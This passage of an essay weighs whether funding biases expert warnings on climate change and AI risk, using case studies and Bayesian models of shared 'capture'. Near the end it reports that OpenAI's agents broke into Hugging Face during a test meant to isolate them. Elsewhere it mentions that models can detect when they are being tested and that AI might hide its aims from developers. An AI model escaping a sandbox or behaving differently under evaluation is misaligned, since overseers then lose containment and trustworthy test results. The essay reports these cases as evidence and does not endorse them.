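To test for selection, outside reviewers would also score every application for quality without seeing the applicant's views on risk. The possible results would support different versions of the charge:

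| Result | Version it would support |
|---|---|
| Funded applicants' private estimates rise more than those of the near misses | Grants change minds |
| Among equally good applications, the donor prefers people with higher estimates | The donor selects believers |
| Private estimates stay level, but funded applicants' papers become more alarming | Grantees write to please the donor |

If none of these appeared in a large enough study, the charge would be hard to defend, at least for that donor's applicants. The study would still miss people who never applied because they assumed a sceptic had no chance. It might also underestimate the effect, because near misses who hope to apply again have the same reason to please the donor as grant winners do, and some near misses will find another donor with similar views.

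That study would require the donor to open its files. An easier version could use an existing survey, with the people who hold the responses privately matching respondents to published grants. Suppose that 2% of the 2,778 researchers in Grace's survey had received money from the main safety donors. That would be about 56 people, enough to detect a doubling of the odds of a given answer but not a much smaller difference, and fewer of them would have answered any one question. The comparison could not show whether the money changed researchers' views or went to people who already held them. But if the funded researchers gave much the same estimates as everyone else, it would be hard to argue that the donors' money explains why AI researchers are worried.

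## Finding support that funding cannot explain

Nobody has measured a funding effect on estimates of AI risk, and the one attempt to measure one in hurricane research yielded little. Readers can still ask how much of the experts' case would hold up if funding did bias the experts. Results that went against the funder's wishes would still count, as would agreement from people the funder does not pay. Evidence that outsiders can check themselves would hold up best, because it hardly matters who paid for it.

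However, such examples are easy to cherry-pick. If a foundation pays for twenty studies and one reaches a conclusion that embarrasses it, the field's defenders will cite that one. Its conclusion is good evidence that the study was honest, but much weaker evidence that the other nineteen were.

### A sceptic's temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, distrusted the standard temperature records. In 2009 hackers released emails from a British climate research unit, and the scandal prompted him to check the records. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project. *Skeptic finds he now agrees global warming is real* (Borenstein, 2011) reports that a foundation set up by Charles Koch provided a quarter of the $600,000 for the research. Koch helped run a large company with oil interests and was a major funder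 of groups that disputed climate science, so he had no obvious wish to see the warming confirmed.

Sceptics had complained that scientists picked convenient weather stations, that growing cities warmed the thermometers, and that adjustments to the data created the trend. The three main groups that tracked global temperature, two in the United States and one in Britain, had relied on stations with long records and had used at most about 8,000 sites. Physics Today's *Earth's land surface temperature trends* (2013) explains how the Berkeley team managed to use about 40,000. Station records often contain sudden jumps, for instance when someone moves a thermometer from a valley to a hilltop. The other groups estimated the size of each jump and corrected for it. Muller's team cut the record at the jump and treated the two pieces as separate stations, which gave them roughly 170,000 fragments. They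 then described every measurement as a sum:

measured temperature = global land average + effect of location + station's own bias + local weather

Local weather should average out to zero over long periods and large areas. The team's program therefore repeatedly adjusted the global average and the station biases until the leftover weather was as small as possible. It weighted each station based on how closely its readings followed those of other stations and how many others were nearby. Nobody decided by hand how much to correct a particular thermometer, which was Muller's answer to the complaint about adjustments.

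Berkeley Earth's *Summary of Findings* reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C in 50 years, and its curve closely followed those of the three older groups. Good and poor stations showed similar warming. *Influence of Urban Heating on the Global Temperature Land Average* (Wickham, Rohde and colleagues, 2013) tested the complaint about cities by using satellite data to pick out the rural sites among 36,869 and comparing their trend with that of the full set. The difference was −0.10 ± 0.24°C per century, so the study did not detect any effect of cities on the global trend.

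Anthony Watts, a sceptical blogger, had helped the team to choose stations. Carbon Brief quotes his promise to accept the result "even if it proves my premise wrong". *Climate Wattage* (Kloor, 2011) recounts that when the result came in October 2011, he complained that Muller had put publicity before peer review. He was right, since the main paper came out more than a year later. It appeared in the first issue of a new journal, so its peer review was not much of a guarantee that the result was sound. But the team had already put its data and code online, so anyone who suspected a mistake could look for it. *Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature*, a reply by Whitehouse published by the sceptical group Net Zero Watch, praised this openness but argued that Muller's conclusions went too far.

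Whitehouse's complaint has some force regarding the cause of the warming, which the 2011 results did not address. Muller (2012) wrote in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* that humans were "almost entirely the cause", because the carbon dioxide record fitted the temperature curve better than solar activity, population growth or simple mathematical functions did. He conceded that this did not prove causation, and two rising curves can easily match by accident. Berkeley Earth's work is therefore strong evidence of warming but weaker evidence that humans caused it. The case for a human cause depends mostly on physics and on other measurements, such as the cooling of the upper atmosphere.

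Muller was also never as far from the mainstream as the headlines about a converted sceptic suggested. He had written in 2003 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history, though he remained doubtful about much else, including the claim that warming had caused Hurricane Katrina. Besides Koch's foundation, Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* lists a fund created by Bill Gates, a foundation of the natural gas industry and the US Department of Energy. Nearly all the donors gave the money without restrictions. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* (2017) says that its grantees "hold full control over their findings". Most funders say something similar, but in this case the findings support the claim.

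The Energy Department, the gas industry and Koch all paid for this work, and its code is published. A critic who says the government bought this result too would have to explain why the other two paid for it and where the fraud is in the code.

### Exxon's private forecasts

Exxon's own scientists were forecasting global warming from the late 1970s. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared those forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from 12 documents dated between 1977 and 2003, some of them internal memos, according to Harvard Magazine's *Documenting Climate Change Deception* (2023). The comparison used a skill score, which for a warming trend is roughly

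skill = 1 − (error in the forecast trend ÷ observed trend)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast of no warming scores zero. If the planet warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a company scientist had predicted 0.25°C, the error is 0.05°C and the score is 75%. The projections that Exxon's scientists modelled themselves also averaged 75%, after an adjustment for the difference between expected and actual carbon dioxide levels, according to press text reposted on the blog plawiuk (2023). The projections NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 28% and 81% on the same measure.

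Exxon planned oil fields decades ahead, so it had a good commercial reason to pay for accurate climate forecasts, whatever it said in its advertisements. It had no reason to pay for alarm, yet its scientists reached much the same answer as researchers on government grants. These forecasts are hardly testimony against interest, since most of the public never saw the memos and the company benefited from accuracy, but that motive makes them more useful here.

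Exxon's scientists did not reach their conclusion about carbon dioxide in isolation. They read the same journals as other researchers, and some of the projections in the company's documents came from outside researchers' models. If the whole field had shared a mistake about carbon dioxide, Exxon's scientists would probably have shared it too. The later temperature measurements rule that out.

Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against Exxon, funded the study by Supran and colleagues. A critic might therefore suspect the researchers of choosing documents that made Exxon look as if it knew about global warming. That suspicion is fair, but the critic can test it by reading the documents and plotting Exxon's projections against the temperature record.

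### When safety donors paid for doubt

The donors behind AI safety have also funded research whose results they might not have liked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events over a year or two. The participants gave probabilities, argued about them in teams for several months and revised them. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

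Open Philanthropy was among the tournament's funders. The Stanford Review, a student paper hostile to effective altruism, says that the same grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, supplies most of the institute's money. A funder hoping for alarming results would have been disappointed by the 0.38% figure, which sceptics have quoted ever since. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. Although the same organisation had brought in both groups, the worried group's median at the end was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

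The experts' higher figure is harder to separate from the effective altruism movement. About 42% of the experts in the tournament said they had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' figures may therefore come from outlook rather than knowledge of AI.

But disappointing the donor does not make the superforecasters' figure more accurate. They earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly, unlike the question of extinction by 2100, and they have done badly on nearer-term questions about AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups' estimates were much too low, though skill at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics may not carry over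 to forecasting catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy also paid directly for skeptical arguments. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about how soon very capable AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Most of the six winning essays argued for less worry. One of the two first-prize essays used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winning essay estimated a chance below 1% that an AI system would by default hide its real aims from its developers.

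A donor that punished all dissent would be unlikely to fund those essay prizes. But they came to less than 0.1% of the $336 million that Stephen McAleese found in the same donor's grants for AI safety, and a sceptic could win $50,000 and still find nobody willing to pay for five years of research.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied threats to humanity, described that worry in December 2021. They had written a paper arguing that the field relied on a narrow, technology-loving set of values that most people do not hold. In a post published with the paper, Cremer wrote that they had lost sleep, friends and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. One disagreement was about whether donors linked to effective altruism would stop funding them and their institutions.

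Cremer and Kemp did publish, and a fear of losing money does not show that any donor would have withdrawn it. But a mistaken fear can silence people as effectively as a justified one, and a count of published papers misses the critics who kept quiet. Cremer and Kemp's account also concerns jobs, which probably affect what researchers say in public more than prizes do. The contest shows that the largest donor would reward criticism it had asked for, but junior researchers may still have thought it safer not to offer any.

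### What people gave up

The usual answer to the claim that people warn about AI for money is to point to statements that harmed the speaker's own interests. What the speakers actually lost varies a good deal.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how his words affected the company, and added that Google had acted responsibly. He was 75 and had already been thinking of retiring, so leaving cost him little money. He also said that a part of him regretted his life's work. That is hard for a scientist to admit publicly, although his warning also makes the work look very important.

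Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI dropped the demand and he kept the shares. Admirers who say he gave up a fortune are therefore wrong, but his refusal is still evidence of his motives because he expected to lose the money when he made the decision.

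Jacob Coxon's case is more mixed. He had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in September 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that his shares would have started to vest after six. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. When Robert Reich, a Stanford professor, pressed him on this in November, Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that a few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

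Coxon's OpenAI shares damage his testimony less than the people mocking him suggest. He wants governments to slow the AI companies down, which would probably lower the value of his shares. His plans may be a stronger reason for doubt from now on, since he intends to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety, where he could well depend on the donors that critics complain about.

*The Stanford Review* also suspects that effective altruists planned the publicity in advance. It points out that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation, from an account less than a week old with no followers. Coxon must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand, and he may have had help. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, answers that no fake grassroots campaign could produce 100 million views in a day. That only partly answers the suspicion,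 since a campaign can start something that then spreads by itself. But arranging an interview before resigning is ordinary for someone who wants people to listen, and it has no bearing on whether he believes what he said.

Coxon was partly describing his colleagues' views when he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is arguably better evidence than Coxon's resignation, because Hubinger was talking about his own area of work while Anthropic was still paying him. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that Robert O'Callahan, who worked on AI chips at Google, quit a job he said he enjoyed because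 he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

Costs like these are good evidence of sincerity. Someone who does not believe in the danger and warns of it only for money has little reason to risk $1.7 million. Rick Perry's charge that experts lie for money fits people like Kokotajlo very badly.

Sincere people are often wrong, though. In 1844 thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October. Some of them left their crops in the fields or gave away their property, and the day passed like any other. Their sacrifices proved that they were sincere. An insider's warning is evidence of more than sincerity only if he has seen something that outsiders have not. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would lead to. He also said that models can now detect when people are testing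 them, which is more useful because other researchers can check it.

Giving up money for a view is equally weak evidence that a person reached it independently. Before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo had worked at AI Impacts, the group that runs Katja Grace's survey, and at another research group close to effective altruism. He was worried about AI long before he had any shares to lose. Selection would produce people like him, who sincerely hold a belief that their social circle shares. Counting resignations doesn't give a fair sample of opinion either, because thousands of employees have stayed. Some presumably think the danger is small, others, like Hubinger, think it is serious, and all are very well paid to remain.

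### Who answered the AI survey

Most of the researchers in Grace's survey gave up nothing, but there are far more of them, and most have no tie to the safety donors. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the survey's own philanthropic funding influenced how its questions were framed.

Since that money went to the surveyors, a biased result would have to come from the wording or from who chose to reply.

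Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part, objecting that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and he thought almost any answers to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He is right that the answers don't show how likely the assumption is. But respondents could still answer zero, and a median of one in a million would not have supported an alarming conclusion. The gap between 38% and 51% in the survey's answers on extinction suggests that wording matters considerably. The same team wrote every version, so a sceptic's questions might have moved the answers further.

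Response is the bigger problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part, or roughly one in seven. If worried people were keener to reply, the survey overstates the worry. Suppose that only a quarter of the researchers invited saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and that they were twice as likely as the others to answer. Their share of the replies would be

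(25 × 2) ÷ (25 × 2 + 75 × 1) = 40%

That is within the range the survey found, so a moderate difference in eagerness could turn 25% into 40%. But this effect has a limit. If 38% of all 2,778 respondents held that view, they would number about 1,056, so even if every researcher who ignored the invitation was entirely unworried, 5% of everyone invited would still hold it. That extreme is very unlikely, because people ignore surveys for many reasons. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't answer hers because she generally ignores strangers' emails that ask her to do more work.

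Mitchell also noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose members tend to worry more about present harms such as discrimination. Including them would probably have lowered the extinction figures somewhat. These objections would be equally good if the National Science Foundation had funded the survey. The funding is a reason to look for such problems. Grace answered that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, but the survey still needs to be checked. A sceptical funder could settle much of the dispute by sending differently worded questions to the same kind of researchers, since anyone can find their names on published papers.

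### What an outsider can check

A reader who trusts no climate scientist can still check a lot of the evidence. The temperature records and Berkeley Earth's code are public, and forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s can be compared with what has happened since. Several prominent critics of the mainstream accept the basic measurement. Richard Lindzen, a sceptical physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Borenstein that it was hard to see how any serious scientist could doubt that temperatures had risen since 1950. Outsiders can check much less about how bad the damage will be in 2100, so the experts' judgement matters more on that question.

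Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 until that year, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. But outsiders can observe how present systems behave, and the incidents of 2026 have given them more evidence.

The best known of these is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test that was supposed to isolate them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI also confirmed it, despite having strong reasons to wish it hadn't happened. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation, which a critic might discount because Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The critic would still have the two companies' accounts. *The Stanford Review* accuses effective altruists of exploiting the attack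 but does not deny that it took place.

How strongly the attack supports a prediction of catastrophe depends on how likely a reader thinks such an attack was if AI is heading for catastrophe, and how likely if it isn't. Suppose that an incident of this kind by 2026 was 80% likely in the first case and 40% likely in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and a reader who began at 5% should move to about 9.5%. Someone who thinks that badly configured tests would have led to such a break-in sooner or later in either case should stay at 5%. The two readers can agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about these probabilities, which are not in the public record. To estimate them, they have to rely on their own judgement or on that of the experts.

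## Calculating how much to discount

A small model gives a rough idea of how large the discount should be. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many experts in either field say what whoever pays them wants to hear. But it shows which of the critics' claims, if true, would most reduce the weight we should give to expert agreement.

Suppose an honest expert affirms a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Her yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.67, which is fairly weak evidence. If ten such experts judge independently and all say yes, their ratios multiply:

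(0.8 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 18,000

That is enough to take a reader who gave the claim one chance in a thousand to about 95%.

### Ten payers or one

A captured expert says yes whatever the truth is. Suppose first that each expert has her own payer and a 50% chance of being captured, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that she says yes is then

claim true: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

claim false: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

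Each yes now has a likelihood ratio of 1.38, and ten together have a ratio of about 26. If the chance of capture is 90%, the probability of a yes becomes 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.93 if it is false, and ten yeses together have a ratio of only about 1.7.

Now suppose that all ten share a payer, who has captured either all of them or none. If the chance of capture is 10%, the chance of ten yeses is

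claim true: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.197

claim false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.100

The ratio is about 2.0. Even a 1% chance of shared capture brings it down from 18,000 to 11.6.

| How capture works | Experts captured, on average | Likelihood ratio of ten yeses |
|---|---|---|
| No capture | 0 | 18,000 |
| Each separately, 50% chance | 5 | 26 |
| Each separately, 90% chance | 9 | 1.7 |
| All together, 1% chance | 0.1 | 11.6 |
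| All together, 10% chance | 1 | 2.0 |

If a critic proved that ten different payers had bought about half of the experts, the ratio would still be 26. Showing just a 10% chance that one payer had bought them all would lower it much further, even though the average number of captured experts would be one instead of five. Ten honest experts would all affirm a false claim only about six times in a million, so even a slight chance of shared capture is a much more likely explanation of a unanimous mistake. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the chance of shared capture, regardless of the experts' number or quality. Critics should therefore focus less on how many experts received grants and more on whether one source of error could have reached them all.

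### Suspiciously perfect agreement

Adding more experts to a group with a shared funder can make their agreement weaker evidence. With a 10% chance of shared capture, unanimous agreement has a ratio of 4.5 for three experts, 2.0 for ten and 1.1 for twenty. A large group of honest experts with this error rate would seldom all agree, even on a true claim, so unanimity makes capture more likely. If the reader began at even odds on the claim, agreement among all ten experts raises the chance of capture from 10% to 67%.

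Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades. They used experimental results in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They supposed that 1% of parades were so badly run that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. A court that started from even odds could then never be 95% sure of guilt, however many witnesses unanimously picked the suspect. They compared this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if every judge on the court condemned him.

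Near-perfect agreement is suspicious only on questions that honest experts should often get wrong. In the 2021 survey of earth scientists, 151 of the 153 climate experts said that humans were the main cause of the warming. A critic might object that if honest experts affirmed a true claim only 80% of the time, about 122 should have said so. But 80% is an assumption, and honest experts agree much more often when the evidence is clear, as astronomers do about the Earth being round. AI researchers give different probabilities of extinction, and it would be very suspicious if they all gave the same one.

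### When a second opinion adds nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a larger number of experts should impress an outsider. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his opinion, even though they are right exactly as often as he is. More generally, a second expert adds something only if

P(second says yes, if the first does and the claim is true) > P(second says yes, if the first does and the claim is false)

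The second expert can fail this test even if she often disagrees with the first. If she agrees with the first expert 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true, her yes adds no evidence. In the model with a 10% chance of shared capture, the tenth yes counts slightly against the claim, because it multiplies the ratio by 0.89.

Goldman also warned that a whole field might exaggerate its evidence to improve its funding prospects, and that outsiders would have trouble noticing. But he thought it reasonable to presume that scientists are partly independent, since they criticise each other's work.

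The philosopher David Coady argued in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle about non-independent believers is not generally true, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey developed a related objection in 2013, which Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* with the example of a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer, but only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. His answer depends entirely on hers, yet it seems to give an onlooker some extra reason to trust the answer they share, because he might have decided that she was unreliable.

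Barnett accepts this but keeps most of Goldman's view. He holds that a second opinion adds no evidence if an onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the first. Chad's agreement with Beth adds nothing if he always copies her, but it adds something if he sometimes refuses to. To apply this to a funded expert, a reader can ask whether she could realistically have reached the other conclusion and said so.

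Experts' judgments can depend on a common source of error even when the experts have no funder in common and no contact with each other. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chick's sex by the same method, which is right 90% of the time, and apply it without error. They all say that a certain chick is male. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict, because they are all wrong whenever the method is. Climate groups with separate budgets could make the same mistake if they relied on the same faulty data, as could AI researchers if they had all accepted the same bad argument. A discount for funding should cover only the part of the dependence that comes from money.

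Dependence can also help. Finnur Dellsén's 2020 proof that agreement among more independent experts is more reliable assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) shows that the result is reversed if they are instead equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false. So correlation alone does not determine how reliable a group is. If one expert shows another why a rival explanation fails, they will agree more often, and may well be right more often. Capture is harmful because it makes agreement on false claims much more common. In the model, a 10% chance of shared capture nearly doubles the chance that ten experts affirm a true claim, but it makes them about 17,000 times as likely to affirm a false one.

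### Why capture is not evidence for the opposite

In all these calculations, the ratio moves towards 1 but never falls below it. If *c* is the chance of capture, the chance that an expert says yes is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8 when the claim is true and *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3 when it is false. The first is larger unless *c* is 1, when they are equal. The same holds for shared capture. A fully captured expert's yes is therefore not evidence for or against the claim, just as the stuck bathroom scale's reading is not evidence about weight.

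This depends on capture being equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A funder who suppresses contrary results breaks that condition. Suppose a company commissions ten studies of its product, publishes the three that favour it and hides the rest. A reader who knows only about the three would give them a ratio of 2.67³, or about 19. A reader who learns that the other seven went against the product should calculate

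(0.8³ × 0.2⁷) ÷ (0.3³ × 0.7⁷) ≈ 0.003

which is strong evidence that the product doesn't work. The missing studies do the damage here, and the funding matters only because it explains why they are missing.

The same can happen if a funder pressures experts mainly when the truth is inconvenient. Gunn and colleagues consider a test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. Some potters' methods can spoil the test, making it come out "British" nearly every time. If 80% of the pots made with these methods are in fact British, an endless run of "British" results leaves an 80% chance that the pot is British. By the same reasoning, if 80% of them are Italian, the chance falls to 20%, so the run of results becomes evidence for Italy.

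A critic using this exception has to produce the hidden results, or at least good evidence that they exist. Joanne Nova's complaint about climate research is not such evidence, because studies that were never funded have no results to hide. The edits to federal climate reports under George W. Bush are not such evidence either, because they played down the science.

### Outsiders and dissenters

One expert whom the payer can't influence can provide stronger evidence than the whole group. With a 10% chance of shared capture, agreement from ten insiders has a ratio of 2.0. Adding an eleventh insider who agrees lowers it to 1.8, while adding an honest outsider who agrees instead raises it to 5.2. Someone else can pay the outsider, as long as that payer was not hoping for a yes. Berkeley Earth was a partial outsider of this kind on the temperature record.

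Dissent within the group helps for a different reason. If capture makes everyone say yes, a single no rules capture out. Nine yeses and one no then have a ratio of about 1,950, compared with 2.0 for ten yeses. The first figure is too large to take literally, because real pressure never works every time. If captured experts say no 2% of the time, the ratio for the nine-to-one split falls to about 15, which is still much stronger evidence than ten yeses.

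In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén applies this idea to climate science. A well-known 2013 study found that, among research abstracts that took a position on whether humans are causing warming, 97.1% supported the claim, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% were uncertain. He argues that this is plausibly stronger evidence than 100% agreement would have been, because a field would be unanimous if everyone had gone along with the majority. He excludes questions on which experts could hardly be wrong, such as the shape of the Earth.

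Dissent within a field can be evidence against a funding argument, depending on who the dissenters are. If they are all retired or paid by oil companies, they were never under the pressure that the critic alleges, so their dissent does not show that others were free to disagree. A dissenter who applies for the same grants as everyone else is much better evidence of that freedom. Even then, dissent counts only against the claim that funding has swayed the whole field, since a funder could sway most researchers and leave a few unmoved.

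Experts can also show independence by disagreeing about related questions. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that a field that accepts an unjustified theory probably reaches agreement too easily, so it would tend to agree about other things too. Climate scientists still disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause. This makes it less likely that they are all just saying what they are expected to say, though a funder who cared about only one answer might leave them free to argue about the rest.

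### How many experts a crowd is worth

Most dependence is less dramatic than everyone being captured at once. When experts give numerical estimates, statisticians often describe it by *r*, the correlation between any two experts' errors. If each estimate has variance *s*², the average of *n* independent estimates has variance *s*² ÷ *n*. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the effective number of independent experts is

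*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of *r* = 0.2, 100 experts count as about 5 independent ones, and so do 1,000, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. Halving the correlation to 0.1 helps much more than adding 900 experts, since the original 100 then count as about 9. Even at *r* = 0.05, the 2,778 researchers in Katja Grace's survey would count as only about 20.

The correlation in this formula, *r*, has to be between the experts' errors, not their answers, because good experts often agree simply by being right. Barnett notes that two experts who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time. Using that agreement as *r* would penalise them for being right. The formula also suits averages better than unanimous votes. It assumes steady, moderate dependence, so it would badly understate the danger from a funder who might have captured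 every expert.

### Climate and AI in the same model

This comparison uses the claims that humans have caused most of the recent warming and that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. It counts each separately funded group of experts as one expert, which is harsh on both fields. It also assumes that every group affirms the claim in its field, which favors the AI claim because AI researchers are divided. Each group's own funder may have captured it, and one common cause may have captured them all.

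| Input | Climate | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Honest group says yes if the claim is true | 85% (80–90%) | 65% (60–70%) |
| Honest group says yes if the claim is false | 20% (10–30%) | 45% (40–50%) |
| Separately funded groups | 7 (5–9) | 3 (2–4) |
| Chance that a group's own payer captured it | 30% (10–50%) | 30% (10–50%) |
| Chance that one cause captured every group | 2% (1–5%) | 10% (5–20%) |

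All of these estimates are guesses. The climate groups stand for countries with their own research budgets, and the AI groups for philanthropy, companies and public universities. The estimate for separate capture is the same in both fields because nobody has measured a funding effect that would justify a difference. Shared capture is more likely for AI, where the donors are few and take each other's advice, than for climate, where it would have to reach governments that want different things. Many of the AI experts, however, have never received money from those donors. The estimates for honest groups differ most between the fields because the evidence on the cause of the warming is much more direct than the evidence on AI risk.

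Let *k* be the number of groups and *g* the chance of shared capture. Let *A* and *B* be the chances that a group says yes when the claim is true and when it is false, after allowing for separate capture. Then

likelihood ratio = (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *A*ᵏ) ÷ (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *B*ᵏ)

For climate, *A* is 0.895, *B* is 0.44 and the ratio is about 20. Across the ranges in the table, the ratio runs from 3.8 to 61. For AI, *A* is 0.755, *B* is 0.615 and the ratio is about 1.6, with a range from 1.1 to 3.5. The ranges for the two ratios do not quite overlap, but slightly different guesses would make them meet.

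Swapping one input at a time between the fields shows where the gap comes from.

| Input swapped | Climate with AI's value | AI with climate's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.6 |
| How well honest groups can tell | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Chance of shared capture | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Number of groups | 7.0 | 1.7 |

The largest difference comes from how well an honest expert can tell whether the claim is true, which does not depend on who pays her. The chance of shared capture comes second for climate but hardly matters for AI. Proof that no common cause had captured the experts would raise the climate ratio from 20 to 144, but the AI ratio only from 1.6 to 1.9.

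The size of the discount also differs greatly between the two fields. Without any capture, the climate ratio would be about 25,000 and the AI ratio about 3.0. Discounting for funding therefore removes much more evidence from the climate scientists' agreement than from the AI experts', but the climate evidence that remains is still much stronger. A reader who began at even odds on the climate claim would still be about 95% sure of it after the discount. A reader who began at 5% on the AI claim would move to about 8% with the discount and 14% without it, a difference of about six percentage points.

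If one of the three AI groups says no, the ratio falls to about 0.96. The reader should then stay at roughly 5% unless the evidence about AI itself gives a reason to change that estimate.

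## Putting the same question to the accusers

Critics who say that money has biased the experts are usually paid by someone too. Anyone who discounts experts for their funding must discount the critics by the same standard, a rule called the consistency check. Rick Santorum thought climate scientists kept finding a problem because their jobs depended on it. After leaving the Senate, he had worked as a paid consultant to Consol Energy, a coal and gas producer, so by his own reasoning his opinion of climate science should count for little. Marc Andreessen suspected the heads of AI companies of supporting safety rules for profit, but his own venture capital firm has billions of dollars invested in AI companies that such rules could make less valuable.

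If a past grant to Yoshua Bengio's institute ties him to Open Philanthropy, then equally thin ties among the critics count too. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that David Sacks, who blames rich donors for the alarm about AI, still held at least 449 stakes in companies with links to AI. Many of these companies were ordinary software businesses that advertise their use of AI. A stricter rule would give a much smaller number, but it would also exclude Bengio's grant.

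### Why "you are paid too" settles so little

Santorum's consultancy does not make climate scientists honest. Take the earlier model of ten experts with one funder, and suppose a reader puts the chance that the funder has captured them all at 10%. A critic then announces that it has. If an honest critic would be three times as likely to say this when it was true, the reader should raise the chance to 25%. The likelihood ratio of the experts' ten yeses falls from 2.0 to

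(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8¹⁰) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 1.3

Now the reader learns that a rival industry pays the critic, who would have made the same accusation whether or not it was true. His accusation is therefore not evidence of capture. Discounting it removes only the suspicion it had added, so the chance of capture returns to 10% and the ratio to 2.0, not to the 18,000 that ten experts certain to be honest would give.

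A critic's own funding is even less of a reason to dismiss an accusation when the critic has provided documents. The page suggesting that the Horizon fellowships had looked for people who shared Open Philanthropy's interests would be just as informative if an AI company had given it to the reporter.

### Willie Soon's contracts

The best-known case of hidden funding in climate research is on the critics' side. Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, attributes most of the recent warming to the sun. In February 2015 *The New York Times* reported, based on documents Greenpeace had obtained through freedom of information requests, that Soon had received more than $1.2 million over about a decade from fossil-fuel companies and donors linked to them. The largest funder was Southern Company, an electricity company that burned a lot of coal. He had not disclosed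 such funding in at least 11 papers since 2008. In his reports to funders he called his papers "deliverables", and one agreement entitled Southern to see drafts and comment before publication.

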